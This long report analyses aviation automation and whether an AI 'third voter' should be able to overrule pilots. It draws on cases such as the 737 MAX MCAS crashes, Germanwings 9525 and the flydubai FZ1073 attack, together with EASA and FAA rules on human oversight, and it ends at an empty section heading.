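After the Lion Air accident, Boeing told crews to use the trim cut-out switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, when a failed sensor triggered MCAS soon after take-off. The switches stopped MCAS but did not undo the nose-down trim it had already applied, and the aircraft was by then flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew apparently turned the electric trim back on to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again. All 157 people aboard died.

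Before allowing the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the FAA required new software that compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, so Boeing chose to disable MCAS rather than risk a false command. MCAS also now acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and it can no longer move the tail further than a pilot can counter with the control column. The European regulator also got Boeing to commit to developing a third source for the angle of attack, calculated from other data.

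### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful systems mostly have a narrow task, a physical trigger, a way for the pilot to cancel, and data that do not all depend on one weak point. Some of the failed systems had these features too, so having them does not guarantee success.

| System | What triggers it | How a pilot can stop it | What a false activation does |
|---|---|---|---|
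| Auto GCAS | A predicted impact with the ground | Override | Pulls the aircraft up |
| Emergency Autoland | A button, low cabin pressure, a long time in levelling mode or no activity | Press one button | Diverts and lands |
| A350 automatic descent | Low cabin pressure and no response for 15 seconds | Respond to the alert | Descends to a safe altitude |
| Airbus angle-of-attack protection | A high angle from sensors that agree | Switch off air data units | Pushes the nose down |
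| Original MCAS | A high angle from one sensor | Cut trim power, then turn a wheel by hand | Pushes the nose down repeatedly |

MCAS had a very narrow task, was triggered by a physical measurement, and had cut-out switches within reach. But its single sensor could be wrong, its authority grew each time it restarted, and cancelling it did not undo what it had already done. A useful cancel option has to leave the pilot with an aircraft that he or she can fly. The A350's descent does this if the crew responds within the 15 seconds, because the rapid descent has not yet begun.

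If Auto GCAS activates when it shouldn't, the aircraft normally climbs, whereas a false stall recovery points it towards the ground. An unneeded pull-up could still injure unbelted passengers or lead to a collision with an aircraft above, but there is usually more room for error above the aircraft than below it. This is some reason to start a third voter with terrain avoidance and leave stall recovery to the systems that already do it.

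Investigators examine crashes and injuries in detail, but nobody counts the flights on which envelope protection prevented a stall. The record for Auto GCAS has the opposite bias, because its developers publicise the saves while nuisance activations mostly stay out of public view. Comparing dramatic cases can therefore show how these systems fail, but not how much safer or more dangerous they make an average flight.

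### The conscious pilot who resists

None of the successes involved a pilot trying to defeat the system. The Arizona student helped Auto GCAS recover his aircraft, and the King Air pilots chose to let Autoland land. An attacker could override Auto GCAS, cancel Autoland with one button, or acknowledge the A350's alert. The service records therefore contain no success rate for overriding a hostile pilot, or even a confused one who keeps taking back control.

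Pilots fought the automation on Lufthansa 1829, Qantas 72 and the two 737 MAX flights. In each case a computer was pushing the nose down, and the pilots were right to pull or trim it up. Their inputs would have looked, from the computer's sensor data alone, just like an attempt to stall the aircraft. An override that locked the pilots out would have made the emergency worse, and on Flight 1829 it could have turned a recoverable fault into a crash.

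A two-out-of-three vote would have worked better than a lock on these flights if both pilots had recognised that the nose should come up, because they could have outvoted the computer without having to find the right switches. But the same rule would not let the computer stop two confused pilots who agreed, and it would not help a healthy pilot flying alone.

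## What past incapacitations and cockpit attacks would have asked of a third voter

The incidents that prompt calls for a third voter often leave only one pilot, or neither, able to vote. On four of the six flights below, at least one pilot was absent, unconscious or badly injured at the critical moment. The questions for each flight are who could have voted and how, which controls an override would have needed, how much time there was for it, and what harm a mistaken intervention would have done.

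### A seizure with the captain out of the cockpit

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville was cruising at 35,000 feet with 205 people aboard. The captain talked with the co-pilot about the weather, noticed nothing unusual and left for the lavatory. The co-pilot had a seizure 36 seconds after the door closed. The Spanish Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's report, *Incident occurred on 17 February 2024 to aircraft Airbus A321, registration D-AISO* (2024), gives the times used to calculate this table.

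| Time since the seizure began | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds | The co-pilot accidentally switches off one of the seven flight-control computers |
| 13 seconds | He begins pushing the right rudder pedal, with a force that reaches 488 newtons and sets off a warning |
| 2 min 45 s | An air traffic controller starts calling and gets no answer to three calls |
| 7 min 21 s | The captain starts trying to get back in |
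| 9 min 58 s | The captain enters the cockpit |

The rudder input rolled the aircraft by 5 degrees and turned it by 2. The autopilot corrected both and kept the aircraft on its planned route. It would have disconnected if the pedal had moved more than 10 degrees from its trimmed position, which takes a force of 450 to 500 newtons. The co-pilot's push was within that range, so the autopilot may have come close to disconnecting when nobody was able to fly the aircraft.

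A vote during those ten minutes would have been tied. The co-pilot's pressure on the rudder pedal would have counted as a vote to turn, the AI system would have voted to hold course, and the captain, outside the cockpit door, had no vote. The autopilot held course only because the co-pilot didn't push the pedal far enough to disengage it. To guarantee that result, the AI system would have needed authority over the rudder and the power to keep the autopilot engaged. To restore the lost flight-control computer, it would also have needed a connection to a switch on the overhead panel.

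An alarm in the cabin would have been simpler and probably more useful. The cockpit warnings sounded within seconds, but only the co-pilot was there to hear them. A computer that detected an unacknowledged warning followed by unanswered radio calls could have alerted the captain about seven minutes before he got back in. A false alarm would have brought him back from the lavatory early, which is much less disruptive than a mistaken automatic diversion. The aircraft was also in no immediate danger while the autopilot worked.

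The end of the episode is a warning for any system that restores a pilot's vote after a sign of recovery. The co-pilot got up and opened the door himself, and the captain found him pale, sweating and moving strangely. Opening the door was a purposeful response to a request, but he was plainly unfit to fly.

With both pilots in their seats, cases like this have usually ended quickly. The Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission found 287 incapacitations in the European incident database for 2019 to 2024, including three in which a pilot suddenly collapsed and moved the controls involuntarily. The autopilot disconnected in two of these, and the other pilot took over at once in all three. The *Final Report* (2024) of Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU) describes a similar recovery from a more dangerous starting point. In October 2022, the first officer of an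 Embraer 175 became incapacitated while flying the aircraft about three minutes after take-off from Dublin. The commander took over, declared an emergency and landed normally. A computer could have added little there and might have interfered.

The Spanish investigators proposed adding a person rather than a vote, recommending that EASA have airlines reconsider leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit. A cabin crew member there could have recognised the seizure, called for help and opened the door. Lufthansa had once required a second person to be present but dropped the rule after concluding that it did not make flights safer.

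### Helios 522, where the pilots would have outvoted the computer

Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737, left Larnaca for Athens on 14 August 2005 with its cabin pressurisation still set to manual after maintenance. Greek investigators found that the crew had not noticed. About five minutes after take-off, as the aircraft passed 12,000 feet, a horn warned of low cabin pressure. The pilots mistook it for the warning of a wrong take-off setting, which uses the same horn.

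The pilots kept climbing and discussed the problem with the airline by radio for several minutes, while lack of oxygen steadily impaired them. Their last reply came at about 29,000 feet, less than eight minutes after the horn first sounded. The autopilot levelled the aircraft at 34,000 feet, flew the programmed route and circled near Athens until the fuel ran out. All 121 people aboard died.

A two-out-of-three vote would have failed in two ways. During the climb, both pilots were conscious but wrong, so a computer that voted to descend would have lost two to one. Later, both pilots were unconscious, and the computer's single vote would have fallen short of the two matching votes required. The aircraft would have kept flying on the settings the pilots had left, as it did.

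A computer with authority to act alone once the pilots fell silent would have had about two and a half hours before the first engine ran out of fuel. Its best chance would have come well before then, while a descent might still have let the pilots recover. To descend, it would have needed control of only the autopilot and engine thrust. If the pilots never woke, it would also have needed a route and control of the wing flaps, landing gear and brakes to land.

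The hard part is deciding when a crew has failed to respond. Airbus's automatic emergency descent waits 15 seconds for the crew to react to a pressure alarm. The Helios pilots did react, but to the wrong problem. A test that accepted any switch movement or radio call would have left them in charge until they passed out. A better test would require the right response, such as starting a descent. A false alarm would then send the aircraft down to about 10,000 feet, which uses extra fuel and may bring it close to other traffic, but a healthy crew could cancel the descent.

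Shortly before the first engine stopped, fighter pilots flying alongside saw someone sit down in the captain's seat, whom investigators identified as a flight attendant. By then there was too little fuel left for him to save the aircraft. If he had got in earlier, a button that started an automatic landing would have been far more useful to him than an AI system that voted on control inputs.

### Air France 011, with two able pilots pulling and pushing

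The pilots of Air France Flight 011, a Boeing 777 from New York, could not see outside as they approached Paris on 5 April 2022. Neither was ill or hostile. The first officer, who was flying by hand, said he was surprised by the bank angle. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, calculated that the aircraft was then banked only about 0.5 degrees to the right (*Other reports*).

The agency found no fault in the controls. FlightGlobal reports that the changes in bank matched the first officer's inputs, and that the aircraft began turning left after a few seconds in which his inputs were, on average, to the left. He called for a go-around (abandoning the approach and climbing away) when the aircraft was 2.1 nautical miles from the runway, at an altitude of 1,117 feet and banked 6 degrees left. He pulled back on the control column, and the captain pushed forward to counter him.

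Both pilots made inputs for 53 seconds, according to BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France*. For 12 of those seconds, they opposed each other with enough force to separate the two linked control columns. The crew then regained control and landed after a second approach. FlightGlobal notes that neither pilot had known the controls could separate.

This is the only one of the six flights on which three voters would clearly have been available for a dispute about control inputs. Suppose the first officer commanded +1.0 in pitch (full nose-up), the captain −0.6 and the computer +0.2. Mid-value selection would have chosen the computer's input, which would have been a good result if the computer was flying a normal go-around. The computer would have needed only the pitch and roll controls and perhaps engine thrust.

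But the pilots' first disagreement might have been about whether to go around. The aircraft was almost lined up with the runway, so a computer that had only the flight data might have voted to continue. If the captain had agreed, the majority vote would have kept a confused pilot descending in cloud. Airlines commonly avoid this by letting either pilot call a go-around, so in effect both must agree to continue an approach. A third voter should not weaken that rule.

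On a standard approach slope, the aircraft would have been about 700 feet above the runway when the first officer made the call. A computer that chose the wrong pitch could have stalled the aircraft or flown it into the ground, leaving the pilots little height to recover. An alert that both pilots were steering would have carried much less risk and addressed the immediate problem that neither had let go.

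A voting system can also respond too late. FlightGlobal describes another French case from the day before, in which the captain of an Air Tahiti ATR 72 turboprop moved the controls to avert a hard touchdown after an unstable approach. On that aircraft, the controls cannot be reconnected in flight once they have separated. If a voting system had taken a couple of seconds to detect the danger, the captain might have had no time to soften the landing.

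### Germanwings 9525, flown down by the autopilot

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings Flight 9525 reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, and the captain left the cockpit. Within a minute, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, which French investigators concluded was deliberate. The captain asked to be let back in about three and a half minutes after the descent began, but could not get in. Controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. A terrain warning sounded for roughly the last 25 seconds. The Airbus A320 hit a mountainside about ten minutes after the co-pilot changed the altitude setting, killing all 150 people aboard.

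As on the Lufthansa flight, the vote would have been one against one. This time the autopilot was carrying out the harmful command, so there was no stick input to reject, and the computer would have had to vote against an autopilot setting.

The aircraft also descended at about 3,500 feet a minute, considerably slower than an airliner may descend after losing cabin pressure. A rule against steep descents would therefore have stopped legitimate emergency descents rather than this one, and holding a depressurised aircraft at 38,000 feet could kill everyone aboard.

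An altitude floor would have worked better than a veto. The computer could have let the aircraft descend but levelled it off safely above the mountains, whatever altitude the pilot had selected. If it had misjudged the pilot's reasons, a crew in a real emergency would still have reached a lower altitude. A floor would do more harm to a pilot who had to ditch or make a forced landing, so that pilot would need some way to remove it, but an attacker would need the same override. A floor would also have gained time, but the co-pilot would still have been alone at the controls.

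The captain was healthy, knew something was wrong and had more than six minutes left, but he was locked out of the cockpit and could not take part in the decision. A voting system could in principle accept a vote from outside, in which case he and the computer would have outvoted the co-pilot. Hijackers who forced a captain to vote for them would still need the computer to judge that the pilot inside was endangering the aircraft, because the system would require two votes out of three. That is an advantage over a simple remote switch, though an outside vote would also give attackers a new system to tamper with.

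Hindsight makes the computer's task look easier than it would have been. Investigators found that on the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had briefly selected 100 feet while he was alone, during a descent that controllers had already cleared. The selection didn't alter the flight path, and a computer that treated every odd selection as hostile would flag many accidental ones. The evidence on the later flight was much stronger, because the descent had no clearance, the selected altitude was below the terrain, and nobody answered the radio. A computer would also have had time to wait for all three signs.

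### Flydubai FZ1073, as far as the public record goes

Some accounts of the attack on flydubai Flight FZ1073 are more authoritative than others. On 30 September 2026, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 diverted to Tabuk, Saudi Arabia, while flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv. It landed with 174 passengers and eight crew, according to Saudi figures in Khaleej Times' *Initial probe indicates flydubai pilot was assaulted by co-pilot* (2026). The Saudi Interior Ministry's preliminary finding was that the co-pilot had assaulted the captain and that both were injured.

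On 3 October the United Arab Emirates' Attorney-General said the investigation had confirmed an attempted "terrorist act", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE investigation finds flydubai co-pilot tried to carry out terrorist act* (2026). Six days later he alleged that the co-pilot had planned to crash the aircraft into a terminal at Tel Aviv's airport. Hindustan Times' *Flydubai incident probe* reports that the co-pilot allegedly confessed in his lawyer's presence and claimed to have acted alone, which investigators were still checking. No court appears to have ruled on the prosecution's conclusions.

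Prosecutors also credited a pilot who was on board to fly the return leg. According to their account in Gulf News' *flydubai incident*, he noticed the cockpit door opening and closing oddly, went in and found the co-pilot attacking the captain. He, a cabin crew member and several passengers restrained the co-pilot. The return flight's captain and co-pilot then regained control.

Press accounts disagree about how help got into the cockpit. According to UA.News' *Kapitan Flydubai opowiedział o ataku drugiego pilota w kokpicie*, the captain told the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National* that he had struggled to open the door himself while repeatedly losing consciousness. He said the co-pilot had struck him several times and then put the aircraft into a steep descent. *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) reports that passengers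 overpowered the co-pilot.

The most precise public evidence about the flight path is data from the tracking service Flightradar24, which show a drop of about 16,625 feet in just over 30 seconds, as FBC News reported. That averages roughly 33,000 feet a minute, more than nine times the Germanwings rate. *The National* gave a less precise but compatible figure of 17,000 feet in less than a minute. Tracking data cannot show who was moving the controls, and only the flight recorders can confirm the path in detail.

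No safety report appears to have followed by early December 2026. Khaleej Times' *UAE's GCAA says investigations ongoing in Dubai-Tel Aviv flydubai flight incident* (2026) reports that the Emirati aviation authority promised to publish its findings. *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia launches air safety probe into flydubai incident, sources say* (Lampert, Hepher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia opened a separate safety investigation, which international practice does not require after a deliberate act. When the airline resumed flights to Israel on 3 December, *Flydubai resumes flights to Israel halted after September pilot crash attempt* (2026) still attributed the account of the plot to the Attorney-General.

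If the captain's account is right, the outcome of a vote would have depended heavily on how the system treated a missing vote. He was injured and sometimes unconscious, so he could not reliably move the controls. If an idle control counts as agreement with the pilot flying, the co-pilot would have had two votes to the computer's one. Under that rule, an attacker could win a vote by disabling the colleague who would have opposed him. If an idle control counts as an abstention, the vote would have been tied, and the computer could have helped only if it had the power to break ties.

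A dive like this is easy for a computer to recognise, because no ordinary emergency descent comes near that rate. Blocking it by mistake would seldom do harm. But the system would have to act quickly. At 550 feet per second, an aircraft would fall 36,000 feet in about 65 seconds, and it would lose 5,500 feet for every ten seconds spent checking the votes. Assuming an airspeed of 800 feet per second, which the public accounts do not give, a pull-up at 2.5 g would then take about another 3,300 feet by the formula used earlier for Auto GCAS.

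The override would have needed control of pitch, roll and engine thrust, and protection against being switched off. Software alone could not provide this on a 737 MAX, because cables connect the pilots' columns to the hydraulic units that move the elevators and ailerons. Airlines would have to add motors strong enough to overcome a person pulling on the column, and engineers would have to ensure that the motors never overpowered a pilot by mistake.

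The recovery also shows why it is hard to decide in advance who may vote. The pilots who brought the aircraft down safely were not its operating crew. A system that recognised only the two pilots named at departure could have rejected the rescuers' inputs while still counting the co-pilot's. A system that accepted anyone in a pilot's seat would also accept an intruder. The people on board solved this quickly because they could see who was attacking whom.

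### Air India 171, where the critical input was a fuel switch

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said that both engines' fuel-control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after take-off. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) explains that the report did not establish why the switches had moved or identify which pilot had said what.

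In July 2026 the government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). They were still examining the thrust control module. In November the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly complete. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reported afterwards that no date had been set for the final report. The cause is still undetermined, so the case can test a third voter only in general terms.

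A third voter connected only to the stick would have had no abnormal input to reject, because the aircraft was climbing normally when the fuel stopped flowing. It would have needed a connection to the fuel controls. Neither pilot said on the recording that they wanted the fuel cut off, so if the system had required a second vote before shutting off both engines, there would have been no majority for it. This holds whichever pilot was speaking, but only if the command came through the switches, because a fault downstream of them could have bypassed the vote.

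The vote would also have had to come before the fuel valves closed. According to the preliminary report, the switches returned to "run" about 10 and 14 seconds after the cut-off. The engines began to relight, but the recording ended about 15 seconds later. A system that kept the fuel on for a second or two while it asked for confirmation would have had a far better chance of preventing the crash than one that reversed the command afterwards.

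Such a short delay would do little harm in an intended shutdown, even with an engine on fire. A flat ban on cutting off both engines would be much more dangerous. When both engines of a Boeing airliner fail, the emergency procedure can require the pilots to move both switches to "cutoff" and back to "run" to restart them. Before blocking a cutoff, the computer would therefore need accurate information about whether the engines were working properly, even in the first seconds of a failure.

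The continuing dispute over Air India Flight 171 shows how hard it can be to establish the order of events. Republic World's *Air India Flight AI171 Probe* describes objections from the Federation of Indian Pilots, which wants investigators to examine the sequence more closely. According to the preliminary report, an emergency turbine was supplying hydraulic power four or five seconds after the fuel interruption. The federation says this took 18 seconds in a simulator, and that the difference could help establish whether a systems failure or the movement of the switches came first. The simulator may not reproduce the accident aircraft faithfully, and the federation itself asks for the two results to be reconciled. Still, specialists with the flight recorders are arguing over the sequence more than a year later, so a computer may struggle to reconstruct it in two seconds.

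### The disagreements that nobody investigates

These six flights are a poor sample of the situations a third voter would face in service, because investigators examine accidents and serious incidents. Two pilots who disagree, talk it over and land normally seldom leave any record, even if one of them was badly wrong. Incapacitations get more attention, but the Spanish national database contained only 30 over ten years and did not record their causes.

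Pilots also sometimes move the controls at the same time without consequences. Airbus found that some of these overlapping inputs are brief, while others are larger, longer, instinctive reactions to something unexpected. BEA's *Dual inputs an underestimated phenomenon on aeroplanes with conventional flight controls* explains that minor overlaps seldom matter unless the aircraft's behaviour surprises the pilot flying, who then tries to counter it. A computer that added its own input each time might cause that surprise.

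An invented example shows how the accident record can mislead. Suppose crews have 10,000 serious disagreements and resolve all but one safely. Suppose also that a third voter would prevent that one accident 90% of the time but turn one in 1,000 of the safe disagreements into an accident. A study of past accidents would find it 90% effective. Across all 10,000 disagreements, though, it would cause about ten accidents and prevent at most one. Researchers could detect this harm only with a record of ordinary disagreements and how they ended.

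The table below leaves out that risk by assuming that the computer judges every situation correctly and has the necessary connections. Even so, a strict requirement for two matching votes might have prevented only one of the three crashes, Air India 171, and that depends on a cause investigators have not established. Letting the computer decide whenever there is no majority would have helped on more flights, but it would also have put the computer in charge when nobody in the cockpit was able or willing to correct its mistakes.

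| Flight | The computer only warns | Two matching votes required | The computer decides if there is no majority | The computer can overrule everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa, 2024 | Could call the captain back about seven minutes earlier | Tie | Holds course, as the autopilot did | Holds course, but could divert needlessly |
| Helios 522, 2005 | The crew misread the warning they had | The pilots win, then nobody can vote | Could descend once both pilots are silent | Could descend while the pilots are still conscious |
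| Air France 011, 2022 | An alert that both are steering might be enough | No two pitch commands match, and the go-around could be voted down | Flies the computer's pitch command | Could cancel a go-around that a pilot wants |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | The co-pilot could ignore it | Tie, unless the captain can vote from outside | Could level off above the mountains | Could level off above the mountains |
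| Flydubai FZ1073, 2026 (attack alleged) | Could summon help but not stop the dive | Tie, or a win for the co-pilot if idle controls count as agreement | Could level the aircraft if he cannot switch it off | Could level the aircraft if he cannot switch it off |
| Air India 171, 2025 (cause not established) | Probably too slow | Could keep the fuel on if the command came through the switches | Could keep the fuel on if the command came through the switches | Could keep the fuel on, but might block an engine restart |

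## What pilots, passengers and regulators accept

Published surveys do not appear to cover whether pilots or passengers would accept a computer's vote on control inputs. The closest surveys cover pilots' memories of illness and fatigue, fighter pilots' views of Auto GCAS, and passengers' willingness to fly on aircraft without pilots. Regulators' positions are clearer, because a system that could overrule a pilot would conflict with several existing rules.

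### What pilots have told researchers

The largest survey was part of an EASA-commissioned study of reduced crews. Rutten and colleagues ran it online from 20 November to 18 December 2023 and reached pilots through airlines, unions and other pilot organisations. They received 6,645 complete responses and used 6,300, just over half of them from captains. The average respondent had almost 19 years of experience.

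The questions were mostly about what pilots remembered. One was how often they had "had to take control of the flight due to subtle incapacitation" of a colleague. The average answers imply these intervals:

| What the pilot remembered | Flight hours between events |
|---|---|
| Asking whether a colleague was too tired to fly | 172 |
| Noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague | 435 |
| Feeling ill and barely fit to fly, or unfit | 625 |
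| Asking whether a colleague was medically fit | 909 |
| Taking control because of subtle incapacitation | 1,667 |

A pilot who flew 700 hours a year would thus take control from a subtly incapacitated colleague about every 2.4 years. This estimate is probably far too high, because a few extreme answers can distort the averages. Some pilots wrote 999, apparently to mean "very often". Pilots reported asking about a colleague's medical fitness 8.57 times in their careers on average, but 54 answers of 999 would produce that average even if everyone else had answered zero. Another 4,646 people started the survey without finishing it, and pilots with a bad experience to report had more reason to finish. It is also unclear how respondents understood "subtle incapacitation". Rutten and colleagues state that the questionnaire did not define it, but the copy in their appendix includes ICAO's definition.

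The simple counts are more reliable. 3,369 pilots had noticed closed eyes when judging a colleague's fitness, and 1,042 had noticed irrational professional behaviour. Pilots are clearly used to watching each other for signs of trouble, but they might still object to a camera doing the same, because it could keep a record of a yawn, which a colleague usually wouldn't.

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect pilots to reject intrusive monitoring. They rule out sensors that record the electrical activity of the heart or brain, including EEG, one of the more promising ways to detect subtle incapacitation. Their expectation is plausible, since pilots can lose their licences over a medical finding, but it is a judgement, because the same project's survey of thousands of pilots did not ask about sensors. Pilots might also accept monitoring under some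 conditions, as many already accept routine analysis of their recorded flight data under agreements that restrict its use for discipline.

Attitudes can change once people use a system. Fighter pilots fiercely resisted Auto GCAS during its development but came to trust it after it was revised and had saved pilots. A developer can learn from a survey that pilots would refuse to wear a headset, but surveys are a poor guide to how pilots will feel about an override after flying with it for five years. Surveys also cannot predict whether a first officer will side with the computer against a captain.

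### What passengers have been asked

In 2017 the investment bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people on pilotless flights. It found that 54% were unlikely to take one and 17% were likely to. UBS was studying how much money airlines could save by removing pilots, so it asked about planes with no pilot on board. An AI system that acts as a third decision-maker would leave both pilots in place, and someone who would refuse a pilotless flight might welcome a computer that could stop a dive.

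Survey answers about an AI system as a third decision-maker would depend heavily on how the question was worded. "A computer that can stop a pilot from crashing" and "a computer that can lock a pilot out" could describe the same equipment. A fair question would mention both possibilities and how often each was expected to happen. Even then, the answers would not reliably predict ticket sales, because few passengers know which pilot commands their aircraft's software can already block.

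Passengers also had little part in the European study. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the key groups the researchers consulted: regulators and other international bodies, associations of pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers and air navigation providers, and the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. The list includes no passenger organisation. The researchers also avoided LinkedIn and public conferences because the topic was sensitive.

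### EASA's conclusion on reduced crews

The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit* reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of aircraft suited to extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during cruise. EASA said it would approve eMCO only once convinced it was at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

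EASA commissioned a study and concluded from it in 2025 that, with today's cockpits and within the limits of the research, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It listed five problems: monitoring for incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet.

Zon and Roelen found that existing monitoring systems are slower and less accurate than a second pilot at detecting incapacitation. They also found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking in general, though a computer could check some predictable tasks.

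Manufacturers did not give Zon and Roelen details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. The study assessed today's cockpit instead of the one manufacturers plan to build, so it does not prove that eMCO would be more dangerous. But EASA expects applicants to prove that their design is safe, and withholding the details makes that harder.

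The conclusion also does not count against adding a third voter to two awake pilots. For eMCO, a machine has to be as good as the pilot it replaces. A third voter would replace neither pilot, so it could be useful even if it noticed fewer problems than a person, provided that it did more good than harm.

EASA's plan to develop a "Smart Cockpit" could help such a system. The cockpit would ease pilots' workload, monitor their performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and include a way to prevent security threats. These functions would first have to prove useful in ordinary two-pilot flights. EASA does not specify whether the security function could overrule a pilot. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency has made any new eMCO rules part of this work instead of starting a separate process for them. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia,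 2025) reports that the timetable had already slipped from a previous target of 2027.

Research on flying with fewer pilots continues in the meantime. An EU funding call, CORDIS's *Next generation aircraft autonomy technologies for cockpit / pilot assistance applications*, is for systems that one pilot could control without a human co-pilot on board. It covers only early development, up to roughly laboratory tests.

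### What final authority allows

US law gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, and ICAO's standards and European law have similar rules. US law also allows that pilot to break any flight rule to the extent an emergency requires. This authority does not mean unlimited control, however, since regulators have certified Airbus airliners whose computers block some of the captain's commands.

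Giving the computer a vote would go further than envelope protection, because the computer and the first officer could together overrule a captain whose command was within the aircraft's limits. The nearest existing procedure is succession of command, which European airlines must set out in their operations manuals for cases where a pilot is incapacitated. If the first officer may take command from an incapacitated captain, a computer's warning could be part of the evidence for taking it. The first officer would still make the decision, and no rule would have to treat the computer as a member of the crew.

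Certification rules are a more direct obstacle to an override. In the United States and Europe, each pilot must have a control that quickly disconnects the autopilot, and the autopilot must not create a hazard if a pilot overpowers it. These requirements protect the crew from a faulty computer, but they also let a hostile pilot switch off a computer that is working correctly. Regulators can write special conditions for features that existing rules do not cover, as they did for Airbus's envelope protection. They would have to decide whether to accept a system that both pilots can cancel together but neither can cancel alone.

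A third voter would also undermine an assumption behind the one-in-a-billion requirement. Rutten and colleagues point out that designers normally count on the crew to notice a failure, understand it, choose a response and have time to carry it out. If the third voter itself fails while one pilot is incapacitated, the other pilot may not have time to do all of this. Designers would have to show that the aircraft stayed safe in the meantime.

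### Certifying a computer that has learned

Engineers usually certify flight software by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and testing it. This works badly for machine learning because the software learns its behaviour from examples, without an explicit rule for each decision. EASA's 2024 guidance therefore asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will work, show that the training data cover those conditions, and make the system's outputs understandable to users. The guidance is for systems that stop learning before they enter service.

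EASA also classifies AI systems by how people and machines share authority. The last column of the table is a judgement about where different kinds of third voter would fit.

| EASA level | Who has authority | Matching third voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | People have full authority | Warns that a command looks dangerous |
| 2: human–AI teaming | People have full or partial authority and oversee the system | Breaks a tie, but either pilot can cancel |
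| 3A: supervised advanced automation | A person has limited authority and steps in when alerted | Flies until a fit pilot takes over |
| 3B: autonomous AI | The system acts without human supervision | Overrules a pilot who cannot cancel |

These levels divide authority between people and a machine, so they are hard to apply when two people disagree. If the first officer and the computer overrule the captain, the first officer would consider the system supervised by a human, but the captain would not. EASA would have to decide which pilot's supervision counts.

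The 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so a third voter that only warned, or that could be cancelled, would have a clearer path to approval than one with a true override. EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency has published its first proposals and is working out how to apply them to particular kinds of operation and to level 3 systems. The EU's AI Act requires EASA to take human oversight into account when it writes such rules.

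The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is less specific. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterward, and recommends introducing the technology gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. Calling a computer a "third voter" comes close to this, although the equipment could do the same job under another name.

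Run-time assurance might make certification easier, because a simple monitor would block commands according to written rules and the AI system would only advise the monitor. Regulators already know how to assess such a monitor.

### Who wants what, and why

Pilot unions want two pilots in the cockpit and generally insist that a human must always be able to override automation. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) also wants experts from outside EASA to help assess the risks of reduced crews. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as proof that commercial pressure can lead to fatal decisions in design and certification. FLYER quotes Juan-Carlos Lozano, an ECA director, calling the push for eMCO "commercially driven".

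Unions also have an interest, because eMCO could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. That interest does not make their safety argument wrong, and EASA's researchers reached the same conclusion about equivalent safety. A manufacturer's interest in sales likewise does not show that its equipment is unsafe. The savings may be smaller than either side assumes. Zon and Roelen expect no economic benefit unless regulators relax the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators plan to.

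Unions might resist adding a third voter to a two-pilot cockpit even though it would not take anyone's job, because the same monitoring could later support the case for removing a pilot. EASA says that a smart cockpit may eventually provide a basis for new kinds of operation. A manufacturer that wanted pilots' support could promise not to use the system to justify removing a pilot, but a later management or regulator might not feel bound by that promise.

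The demand for a human override at all times is ambiguous when there are two pilots. It could mean that the pilots together must be able to overrule the machine, which a two-out-of-three vote allows. It could also mean that each pilot alone must be able to, which rules out a vote and any other system that stops a hostile pilot. The best argument for this stricter version comes from flights such as Lufthansa 1829 and the two 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots were right to fight the computer. But on Germanwings 9525, an override available to each pilot would have helped only the attacker.

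Manufacturers argue that airliners are already automated enough for one pilot to fly alone for long stretches of cruise. Andrea Boiardi, an EASA manager, has said that the most advanced aircraft could be suitable, and AviTrader names the Airbus A350 and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X. Tim Perry of the Air Line Pilots Association in Canada replied that two pilots are safest. His objection holds even if automation handles normal flight well, because the second pilot matters most when something unexpected happens.

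### After the flydubai attack

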